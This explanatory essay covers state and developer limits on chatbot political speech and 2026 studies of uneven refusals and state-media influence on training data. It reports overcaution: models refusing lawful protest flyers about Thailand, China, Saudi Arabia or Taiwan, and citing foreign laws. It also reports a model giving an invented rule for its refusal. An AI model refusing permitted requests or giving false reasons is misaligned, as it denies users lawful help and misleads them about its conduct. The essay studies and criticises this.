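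China's final rules for public generative AI are milder than the first draft. According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, the April 2023 draft would have imposed fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and required a government review of every model. The final version dropped those fines and requires companies to take effective measures instead of guaranteeing a result. But officials can still punish companies under other laws or suspend a service.

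The government says it aims to balance innovation with security. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues object that the rules amount to "anticipatory censorship", because companies must suppress answers before anyone asks for them. The rules serve some ordinary purposes, such as preventing discrimination and protecting privacy. However, they also list criticism of the political system as a danger, and the government being criticised decides whether a company has complied.

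### Turkey: an order against individual posts

Grok has an account on X and replies publicly when users mention it in a post. Each reply has its own web address, so a government can block it like any other post.

On 9 July 2025, a court in Ankara blocked about 50 of Grok's posts. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) identifies the court as the 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace. Prosecutors said the posts insulted President Erdoğan, the country's founder Atatürk and religious values. Turkish law punishes such insults with up to four years in prison, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025).

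Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* reports that X removed some of the posts and hid others from users in Turkey. Blocking a post does not alter the model, so Grok could have written the same thing again to another user. Bianet attributes the insults to a temporary change in Grok's content filters, which xAI later reversed. The reversal probably affected Grok's later answers more than the court's order did.

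The court relied on national security and public order, two of the grounds in Article 8/A of Turkey's internet law. İFÖD's *Sanctions under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651* explains that a judge can order a block directly, or the president's office or a ministry can ask the head of the telecommunications regulator, BTK, to order one. Platforms and internet providers then have four hours to comply. BTK has 24 hours to send its order to a judge, who has another 48 hours to decide whether the block is lawful, so a post can disappear days before the ruling. An order should cover only the offending page or post, unless blocking only that page or post is technically impossible or would not work.

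In September 2025, a Turkish court ordered a block on Grok's entire X account. The block would prevent people in Turkey from getting replies by mentioning Grok in a post, but they could still use the separate chatbot inside X. X had not carried out the order a year later, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds*.

Stockholm Center for Freedom also lists 12 other posts blocked in four cases between February 2025 and August 2026. If the dates are right, news reports at the time were wrong to call the July order the first against Grok. These posts covered allegations about officials and politicians, including favouritism in public hiring, stock-market manipulation and fake diplomas, rather than insults. According to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court*,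 the court that blocked the three posts about stock-market manipulation also blocked 177 news reports and social media posts on the subject.

The Turkish government says the insult laws protect the dignity of the president's office, while critics say it uses them to silence dissent. İFÖD, a Turkish group that campaigns against censorship, points out that the Constitutional Court allows Article 8/A orders only against content that is plainly unlawful and a clear threat to public order. İFÖD examined 1,388 decisions issued between 2020 and 2025 and found that the lower courts applied this test in none of them. The objection is strongest in the later cases, since it is hard to see how an allegation about a civil servant's exam threatens national security.

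Faruk Çayır, a lawyer quoted by Stockholm Center for Freedom, fears that the authorities will next try to stop chatbots from answering any questions on certain subjects. That would require changing the model, its instructions or its filters, and would affect answers before anyone had read them.

### India: the approval rule that lasted two weeks

In February 2024, an Indian user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way, but it was more cautious about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister for information technology, said the answer violated India's internet rules and several provisions of its criminal law. Google said it had acted quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics.

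On 1 March, a few weeks before a general election, Chandrasekhar's ministry told companies in an advisory to obtain the government's "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It also told them to prevent bias and threats to the electoral process. Chandrasekhar said the permission rule applied to large platforms and not to start-ups, but the advisory did not make this distinction.

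Technology companies objected to the delay and uncertainty, and lawyers questioned whether a ministry could create a licensing system through an advisory. The permission requirement also raised a free-speech concern, because officials could have withheld permission from a chatbot that criticised the government. This was a reasonable fear given how the dispute began. On 15 March, the ministry replaced the advisory, dropping the permission requirement but still telling companies to label unreliable models.

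Google also began restricting Gemini's answers about the Indian election that month. The minister's complaint may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Google had announced in December 2023 that it would limit answers about elections in 2024. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues note that India still has no dedicated AI law and warn that its existing laws may lead companies to remove lawful speech.

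### The European Union: a duty to assess risks

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function.

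OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Article 34 of the DSA, formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), requires the company to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* lists illegal content, elections, public security, fundamental rights, and the welfare of children and other users among the subjects to assess. OpenAI must then take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit, and give approved researchers access to data.

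The law does not specify which answers ChatGPT must give or refuse. It does not require political neutrality or, unlike China's rules, official approval before launch. Freedom of expression is one of the interests OpenAI must consider. If OpenAI found that ChatGPT sometimes gave the wrong date for an election, it could make ChatGPT refuse all questions about voting, but that would keep correct information from voters and create another risk to assess. Linking to the election authority's website would correct the error with less harm.

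It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. ChatGPT often answers from its parameters without searching the web, which is why the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would also have to assess. They add that the way ChatGPT chooses and cites news sites could affect media pluralism, which Article 34 mentions.

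The Commission says the designation will subject ChatGPT to scrutiny that matches its influence. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, writing before the designation, objected that EU law defines "systemic risk" poorly. A company that faces a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover may decide it is safer to refuse too many requests than too few. Under the DSA's introductory text, companies should also consider misleading information even when it is legal, which adds to this concern.

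The DSA leaves other EU and national laws to define illegal content and gives the Commission no power to ban additional kinds of speech. Some critics therefore overstate the law's reach when they say it lets the Commission decide what is true. The worry about excessive caution is more plausible. Researchers could test it by asking ChatGPT the same lawful questions before and after January 2027.

### The United States: conditions on federal purchases

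In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should not favour "ideological dogmas"; the order's main example is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

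In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the order's principles into their contracts and to request documents such as a developer's acceptable-use policy and a description of the model. An agency that cancels a contract because the developer broke these terms can charge the developer for the cost of removing the model. The order allows companies to show compliance by disclosing system prompts or test results, and agencies should avoid demanding the model's parameters where feasible.

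The order does not regulate chatbots sold to the public, and a developer could comply by giving the government's version a different system prompt. But if the developer instead retrains a model that it also sells to the public, those users will get the changed answers too.

The order's stated purpose is to keep ideology from making AI answers less accurate. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in its pictures. Critics reply that the order is not neutral, because it names DEI as a dogma but no conservative belief. They also fear that companies will adjust their models to please the government, a valuable customer. In the order's defence, any buyer may decide what to buy, and American courts give the government more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. But the courts do not let the government use a contract to control what a company says outside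 the contracted work.

A more recent proposal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, could directly affect chatbots used by the public. In July 2026, The Future of Free Speech (2026) argued that the FTC's draft policy statement on "suppression of accuracy in AI systems" would violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. The FTC could not defend the policy as a customer's choice of products, because it would be acting as a regulator.

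### Developers' rules on politics

Developers also restrict political answers without government orders. Their rules mainly limit what the chatbot will discuss and what customers may use it for.

For the 2024 elections, Google made Gemini decline questions about candidates and parties and suggest Google Search instead. This reduced the risk of false answers but also blocked simple factual questions. OpenAI let ChatGPT discuss politics but blocked it from generating images of candidates. In the month before the 2024 US election, ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and other leading politicians. OpenAI relaxed this rule in March 2025, when it began to allow images of public figures who had not opted out.

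OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit using its services for political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the rule to deceptive or disruptive activities and the targeting of voters. Under the narrower rule, a volunteer can ask Claude for help with an honest campaign leaflet. A ban on all campaigning rules out this kind of ordinary democratic participation, so it restricts much more than disinformation.

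Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues compared eight companies by reviewing their policies and sending each company's model 64 lawful but controversial prompts. Outright refusals had become rare since the think tank's first study, in February 2024, except from Alibaba's Qwen3, which systematically refused. Most of the models were more willing to set out a general argument than to write a social media post expressing the same view. This may be because a post is ready to publish.

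Grok 4 got a perfect score on the prompts and ranked first overall, but its overall score was only 65.2% because the ranking also covers matters such as transparency and training. GPT-5 scored 60.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 58.6%, while Qwen3 came last with 21.9%. Companies have since replaced these models. The prompt score also would not reveal a hidden instruction like the one about Musk and Trump that xAI removed from Grok in February 2025.

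The companies' rules on hate speech and disinformation were mostly vague, and none of the companies disclosed the data or details of the training that teaches a model which answers are harmful. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues assume that the models' training data are broadly similar, so they attribute the differences in the models' answers mainly to design choices. Nobody outside the companies can check that assumption without access to the data.

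### Which chatbots a platform admits

A platform can also influence answers by deciding which chatbots its users can reach. In October 2025, Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business messaging service to exclude companies whose main product there is a general-purpose AI assistant. A bank or an airline can still use AI to answer its customers.

The ban took effect for existing services on 15 January 2026, and ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot left WhatsApp, where Meta AI remained available. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp. Meta said it had built the service for businesses to talk to their customers, and that chatbots put too much strain on its systems.

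People could still open ChatGPT in its own app, so the ban did not suppress any particular opinion. But anyone who wanted a general assistant inside WhatsApp now had to accept Meta's rules on what the assistant would discuss. If Meta AI refused to answer a question, the user could no longer ask a competitor within WhatsApp.

Regulators have treated Meta's ban on rival chatbots as a competition problem. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban during an investigation, and the European Commission opened a case covering the rest of the European Economic Area. Brazil's authority also ordered a suspension in January 2026. The following month, the Commission told Meta that the ban appeared to break EU competition law and that it intended to order temporary access for competitors. Meta responded in March by offering to admit them in Europe for 12 months for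 a fee, though a high enough fee could keep out smaller companies almost as effectively as a ban. The regulators' orders and objections were provisional, not final findings that Meta had broken the law.

Messaging platforms in China have less freedom to choose, because any chatbot they offer to the public must comply with the Interim Measures. Since April 2025, users of WeChat, the country's dominant messaging app, have been able to add the assistant Yuanbao as a contact. Yuanbao is made by WeChat's owner, Tencent, and can use DeepSeek's models as well as Tencent's own. Under the Measures, the company that offers a chatbot is responsible for its answers even if another company developed the model. Tencent therefore has a reason to add its own filters, so researchers cannot determine what Yuanbao will refuse inside WeChat by testing DeepSeek's app.

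## Restrictions that reach users in other countries

Governments mostly enforce their speech laws at home, but a company usually sells the same model around the world. A model that learns a restriction from one country's laws or media may apply it to people in countries where the same words are legal. Two studies published in 2026 looked for this. One counted how often models refused to criticise governments, and the other compared answers to the same political questions in different languages.

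### The Oversight Board's study

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Meta created the Board, a group of experts that reviews the company's decisions about posts on its platforms. Meta funds the Board through a trust but had no role in the study.

In March 2026, the researchers sent the models seven kinds of request in English. Two were for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick criticizing a leader or institution. Three were for yes-or-no opinions on whether the leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to protest against it. The last two were for an argument justifying violence against the leader or institution and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

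The requests concerned ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey have laws against criticising the authorities and actively enforce them. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. For each place, the researchers asked about a named leader, a high office, an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. They repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 usable answers.

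The tests ran without the cloud services' optional safety filters, so the results describe the models and not the finished chatbots. A program sorted the answers into refusals and compliance, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a test sample. It also counted a flyer or limerick as a refusal if the text was neutral or flattering.

On average, the models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places, compared with 14% for the others. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a rate of 45% for China. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the Oversight Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27, so the odds were clearly higher, but how much higher is very uncertain. The comparison covers only ten places,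 and repeating each request doesn't change that.

The models differed greatly. The table shows the refusal rates for flyers and limericks from eight of them:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
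| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

GPT-5.2 treated the two groups almost equally, but it refused about a quarter of the requests in each. The companies have since released newer models, so these rates don't describe today's chatbots.

### Foreign laws and missing rules

Some refusals mentioned a law that did not apply to the user. When asked for a flyer against the King of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not write anything that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which make it a crime to insult the monarch. DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to criticise the Saudi government partly because the flyer might break Saudi law. Llama 4 Maverick warned that criticising government leaders could be illegal in China.

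Other refusals cited a rule that the Oversight Board could not find. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's President Erdoğan. In one refusal, it said it could not make such material about world leaders and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, while writing none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the Thai king.

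The stated rule can mislead users even if it did not cause the refusal. A user who believes that Claude never criticises politicians has no reason to suspect unequal treatment.

The companies have said little. Several did not immediately reply to the Associated Press when the study came out in July, according to Tang (2026) in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*. A month later, Meta declined to comment to Fortune, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. The companies are not obliged to answer, and Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that the Board has no formal way to influence the policies of those it tested.

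### Opinions and violence

The models refused 41% of the requests for an opinion about either group of places. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of the permissive places. They were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the governments of the restrictive ones.

The models' written reasoning suggests that risk explains why these two results seem to conflict. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in a restrictive place, 133 (57%) mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 18 of the 145 (12%) that advised against it in a permissive place. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive government and usually cited human rights, yet it advised against protests in all five restrictive places. By contrast, DeepSeek-V3.2 sided with the government in all 60 of its opinions about China, and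 DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of its 56.

The models refused more than 90% of the requests involving violence, both for restrictive places and for permissive ones. Only Grok 4 Fast showed a meaningful gap, refusing 89% of these requests about restrictive places and 61% of those about permissive ones.

### What the models knew about the user

The researchers sent every request from an internet address in Australia, where criticising these governments is legal. The Oversight Board concludes that people planning a protest in Brisbane against China or Saudi Arabia might get less help from a chatbot.

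The experiment does not quite test this, because the models had no way of knowing where the user was. The context contained only the request and a short system prompt telling the model to be helpful and follow instructions, and neither mentioned Australia. The flyer request also placed the protest in the country concerned. A model that refused to write a flyer for a protest in Thailand might have written one for a protest in Brisbane against the Thai king.

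Even so, the study shows that one country's restrictions can affect users in other countries. A Thai exile in Australia who wants to help protesters in Bangkok could send the same request as the researchers. The limerick request did not mention a protest.

### How state media can reach an answer

In the second study, published in Nature in May 2026, Waight and colleagues linked favourable answers about China to state media in training data.

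In China, the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers a script to print, and other websites then copy the wording. In CulturaX, the collection of web text that the researchers searched, only 12% of the documents that matched state-coordinated text came from a known government or news site. Censors also remove criticism. State outlets tend to be free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers or try to stop AI companies from using their articles. A program that gathers web pages for training will therefore find many copies of the official account and few challenges to it.

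Each copy of an official Chinese text in the training data makes the model a little more likely to continue a sentence as that text does. This affects Chinese answers more than English ones because the two languages use different tokens. The model draws more on what it learned from Chinese text when asked a question in Chinese, and more on English text, over which the Chinese government has much less control, when asked in English.

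Waight and colleagues tested each part of this account separately. In CulturaX, they found 41 times as many documents matching state-coordinated text as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This exaggerates the difference because it compares wording copied anywhere on the web with the pages of a single site. When they searched for wording copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, between 3% and 24% matched state-coordinated text, depending on the keyword.

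OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested the models for memorised text. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it could produce the rest almost exactly. Five commercial models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for common phrases from other Chinese web pages, so the models' training data probably included state-coordinated text.

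### The size of the language effect

The training experiment used Llama 2, an open-weight Meta model trained on very little Chinese text. After further training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers to Chinese-language questions were more pro-government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. The original model described China as an autocracy, but the version retrained on 64,000 articles described it as a democracy.

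The effect spread most strongly to languages that share written characters with mainland Chinese, which supports the explanation based on tokens. It was largest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. The articles were the last Chinese text the model was trained on, and recent examples tend to influence a model more than earlier ones. The 80% figure therefore shows that state media can shift answers, but it doesn't measure how far state media has shifted the answers of any commercial model.

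Besides human raters, Waight and colleagues used another model as a judge to compare commercial models' answers in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that the judge could not tell which was which. If language made no difference, the judge would pick the Chinese answer as the more favourable one about half the time. It did so for 68.8% of Claude Sonnet's answers, 72.6% of GPT-3.5's, 84.0% of GPT-4o's and 88.2% of Claude Opus's. The result was similar for questions that real people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. These percentages don't measure how much more favourable the Chinese answers were, and the difference in any one pair could be small.

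These models are all old now, so the researchers repeated the tests on newer ones. Messing (2026), a co-author, reports that every current model they tried still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed more of the state-media phrases.

In the newer tests, models tended to give more pro-government answers in the local language when the country had less press freedom. The correlation was −0.89 across 38 countries, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Countries with little press freedom also differ in other ways, such as how much they publish online, so press freedom may not be the only cause. In the original study, researchers also asked about the United States and China to check whether models were simply more positive in certain languages. The pattern appeared only for questions about the country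 where people speak the language.

Neither study found proof that a government had deliberately manipulated the models. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the Nature researchers say they have no evidence that governments were trying to influence the models' answers, though they expect some to try in future. The scripts were meant for Chinese readers, and Xi Jinping's government was publishing them long before ChatGPT existed. However, the tests cannot rule out that a government also planted text for AI companies to collect, because the results would probably be the same.

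### Which explanation fits

Together, the two studies provide only weak evidence that Chinese propaganda caused American models to refuse requests. The Oversight Board asked its questions only in English, a language in which Waight and colleagues expect Chinese state media to have less influence. A model that had learned from propaganda would also be more likely to praise the government than to refuse a request for a flyer on legal grounds.

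Training data could also cause refusals by teaching a model to associate criticism of the Thai king with crime, since English-language news contains many accurate reports of people going to prison for insulting him. But Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the flyers and limericks, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of those about restrictive places. If the two models learned from similar web text, the difference must come largely from later training. The Board thinks that training data may explain the weaker patterns and that later training may explain the more consistent ones.

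Legal caution could explain the refusals that mention lèse-majesté. All six companies tell their users to obey local laws, and a model could have learned to apply this advice too broadly. But legal caution does not explain why Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick both wrote all five flyers against Erdoğan, since insulting the president can lead to prison in Turkey.

Concern for the user's safety is a better-supported explanation. Most models refused to write flyers more often than limericks, and a person is more likely to hand out a flyer in front of the police. The frequent mentions of risk in the opinion answers also support this explanation, although a model's written reasoning does not reliably show what caused its answer. If the explanation is correct, some of the refusals had a reasonable aim, but a warning would serve it better, since the user may already know the risk and have decided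 to take it.

Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of the requests for flyers and limericks about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other four permissive places. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 47.5% and 7.5%. Taiwan is a democracy where people can freely criticise the president, so neither law nor danger explains these results. The models may have learned to avoid Taiwan as a sensitive subject, whatever the request. The wording of the requests could also have affected the results, since there were only two kinds of request for criticism.

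No single cause explains the behaviour of all the models. Safety concerns probably explain much of Llama's behaviour, and sensitivity to the subject probably explains some of Claude's. DeepSeek's praise for China probably has other causes, such as the Chinese rules its developer must follow.

### Tests that could separate the causes

Researchers could start by changing the protest's location in the request. If a model refuses to write a flyer against the Thai king for a protest in Bangkok but writes one for a protest in Brisbane, it is reacting to the law or the danger in Thailand. If it refuses both, it is more likely to be avoiding the king as a subject.

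Researchers could test the effects of law and danger separately by describing an invented country in the prompt. One version would have an unenforced law against insulting the president, and another would have no such law but police who beat protesters. Liu and colleagues have used a fictional place to rule out general caution about politics as an explanation, but they did not vary its laws and dangers separately.

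A request for a flyer that praises the government would test whether a model refuses because the subject is sensitive, since praising Xi Jinping in Beijing is neither illegal nor dangerous. If the model refuses requests for praise as often as requests for criticism, the subject itself is the likely cause.

The role of training data is easiest to study in open-weight models. When a developer publishes versions of a model from before and after it was trained to refuse, researchers can compare them. A slant in both versions probably comes from the data, while one that appears only in the later version must come from the later training. Researchers can also compare a model's answers in different languages. Messing found that DeepSeek V4 Pro strongly favoured China in English as well as Chinese, which is hard to attribute to Chinese-language web pages alone.

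A chatbot that searches the web can also pick up state media that it wasn't trained on. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China users, and found that they exposed people to such claims more often in Mandarin than in English. It attributes the difference to the sources the chatbots use in each language. Repeating the questions with web search switched off would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

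### Can an accident be censorship?

The Oversight Board says the refusals could amount to "censorship-by-proxy", whether or not anyone intended them. Calvert calls them censorship outright, while accepting that nobody knows the cause. In *An Export We Don’t Want*, Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the study, writes that a lack of proper checks by the companies could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

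One argument for using the word "censorship" broadly is that the user doesn't get the flyer, whatever the cause. Another is that somebody did intend to suppress the criticism, since Thailand's lèse-majesté law exists to stop people from insulting the king. A chatbot that applies the law abroad extends its effect.

However, using "censorship" for both a court order and a side effect of training makes it unclear who needs to act. A government can withdraw an order, but only the developer can correct the model. Users can also write the flyer themselves or switch to a model that will, which people under a censor usually cannot do. "Content restriction" is the more accurate term for the refusals until somebody establishes their cause. The companies in the study have had information since July 2026 that their models refuse lawful criticism of some rulers but not others, and the case for calling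 the refusals censorship becomes stronger if they choose to leave the models that way.

In the Nature study, the user does get an answer, but it is slanted because officials had already censored criticism on the Chinese web. The answer does not identify that censorship as the source of the slant.

### Proposed remedies

The Oversight Board wants companies to check for effects on human rights at every stage, from choosing the training data to releasing the model. It also asks them to publish their rules for handling government demands, disclose how they respond to those demands, and tell users when a law or policy has affected an answer. Businesses that build on a model should get similar information, because otherwise they may unknowingly pass on a restriction.

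Some evidence supports user notices, but it comes from social media. In 2024, Meta began telling people why it had removed their posts, including when a government had requested the removal, and published evidence that the notices reached users. This shows that a company can deliver such notices, but not that they reduce unjustified removals. Notices would also be harder to provide for a chatbot, because Meta can record why it removes a post, while a model that refuses because of its training leaves no such record. If a chatbot company asked the model for the reason, users might get more invented rules.

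Social media companies limit the reach of local laws by hiding a post only in the country that bans it. A chatbot company could similarly apply a country's legal restrictions through a filter or system prompt for users there, rather than training the model to follow them. The restrictions would then not affect users in other countries.

Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher whom Tang interviewed, suggests that developers stop treating thousands of copies of one state narrative in training data as thousands of independent voices. Ordinary removal of duplicates is not enough, since Waight and colleagues found the matching documents in CulturaX after its creators had already removed duplicates. A developer would have to look for passages copied into otherwise different pages.

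Carrasco-Farré also recommends testing models in several languages. A company could close any gap this revealed by, for example, translating every question into English before the model answers, but Waight and colleagues warn that this would remove only the visible symptom. Existing checks can also miss differences between countries. Osmonbekov notes that Anthropic reported a score of 94% on its own test of Claude's political even-handedness, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 43 percentage points in the Board's study.

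No published before-and-after test has yet shown that any of these measures makes a model treat governments more equally. The best evidence that developers could achieve this is that Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast wrote flyers and limericks about every government in the study. But these models also complied most often with requests to write about violence. Gemini 3 Flash produced a justification for attacking the authorities in 46% of attempts, more than any other model. Training a model to refuse less might lead to both more equal treatment and more harmful answers, so a test of any remedy should count harmful answers as well as refusals.
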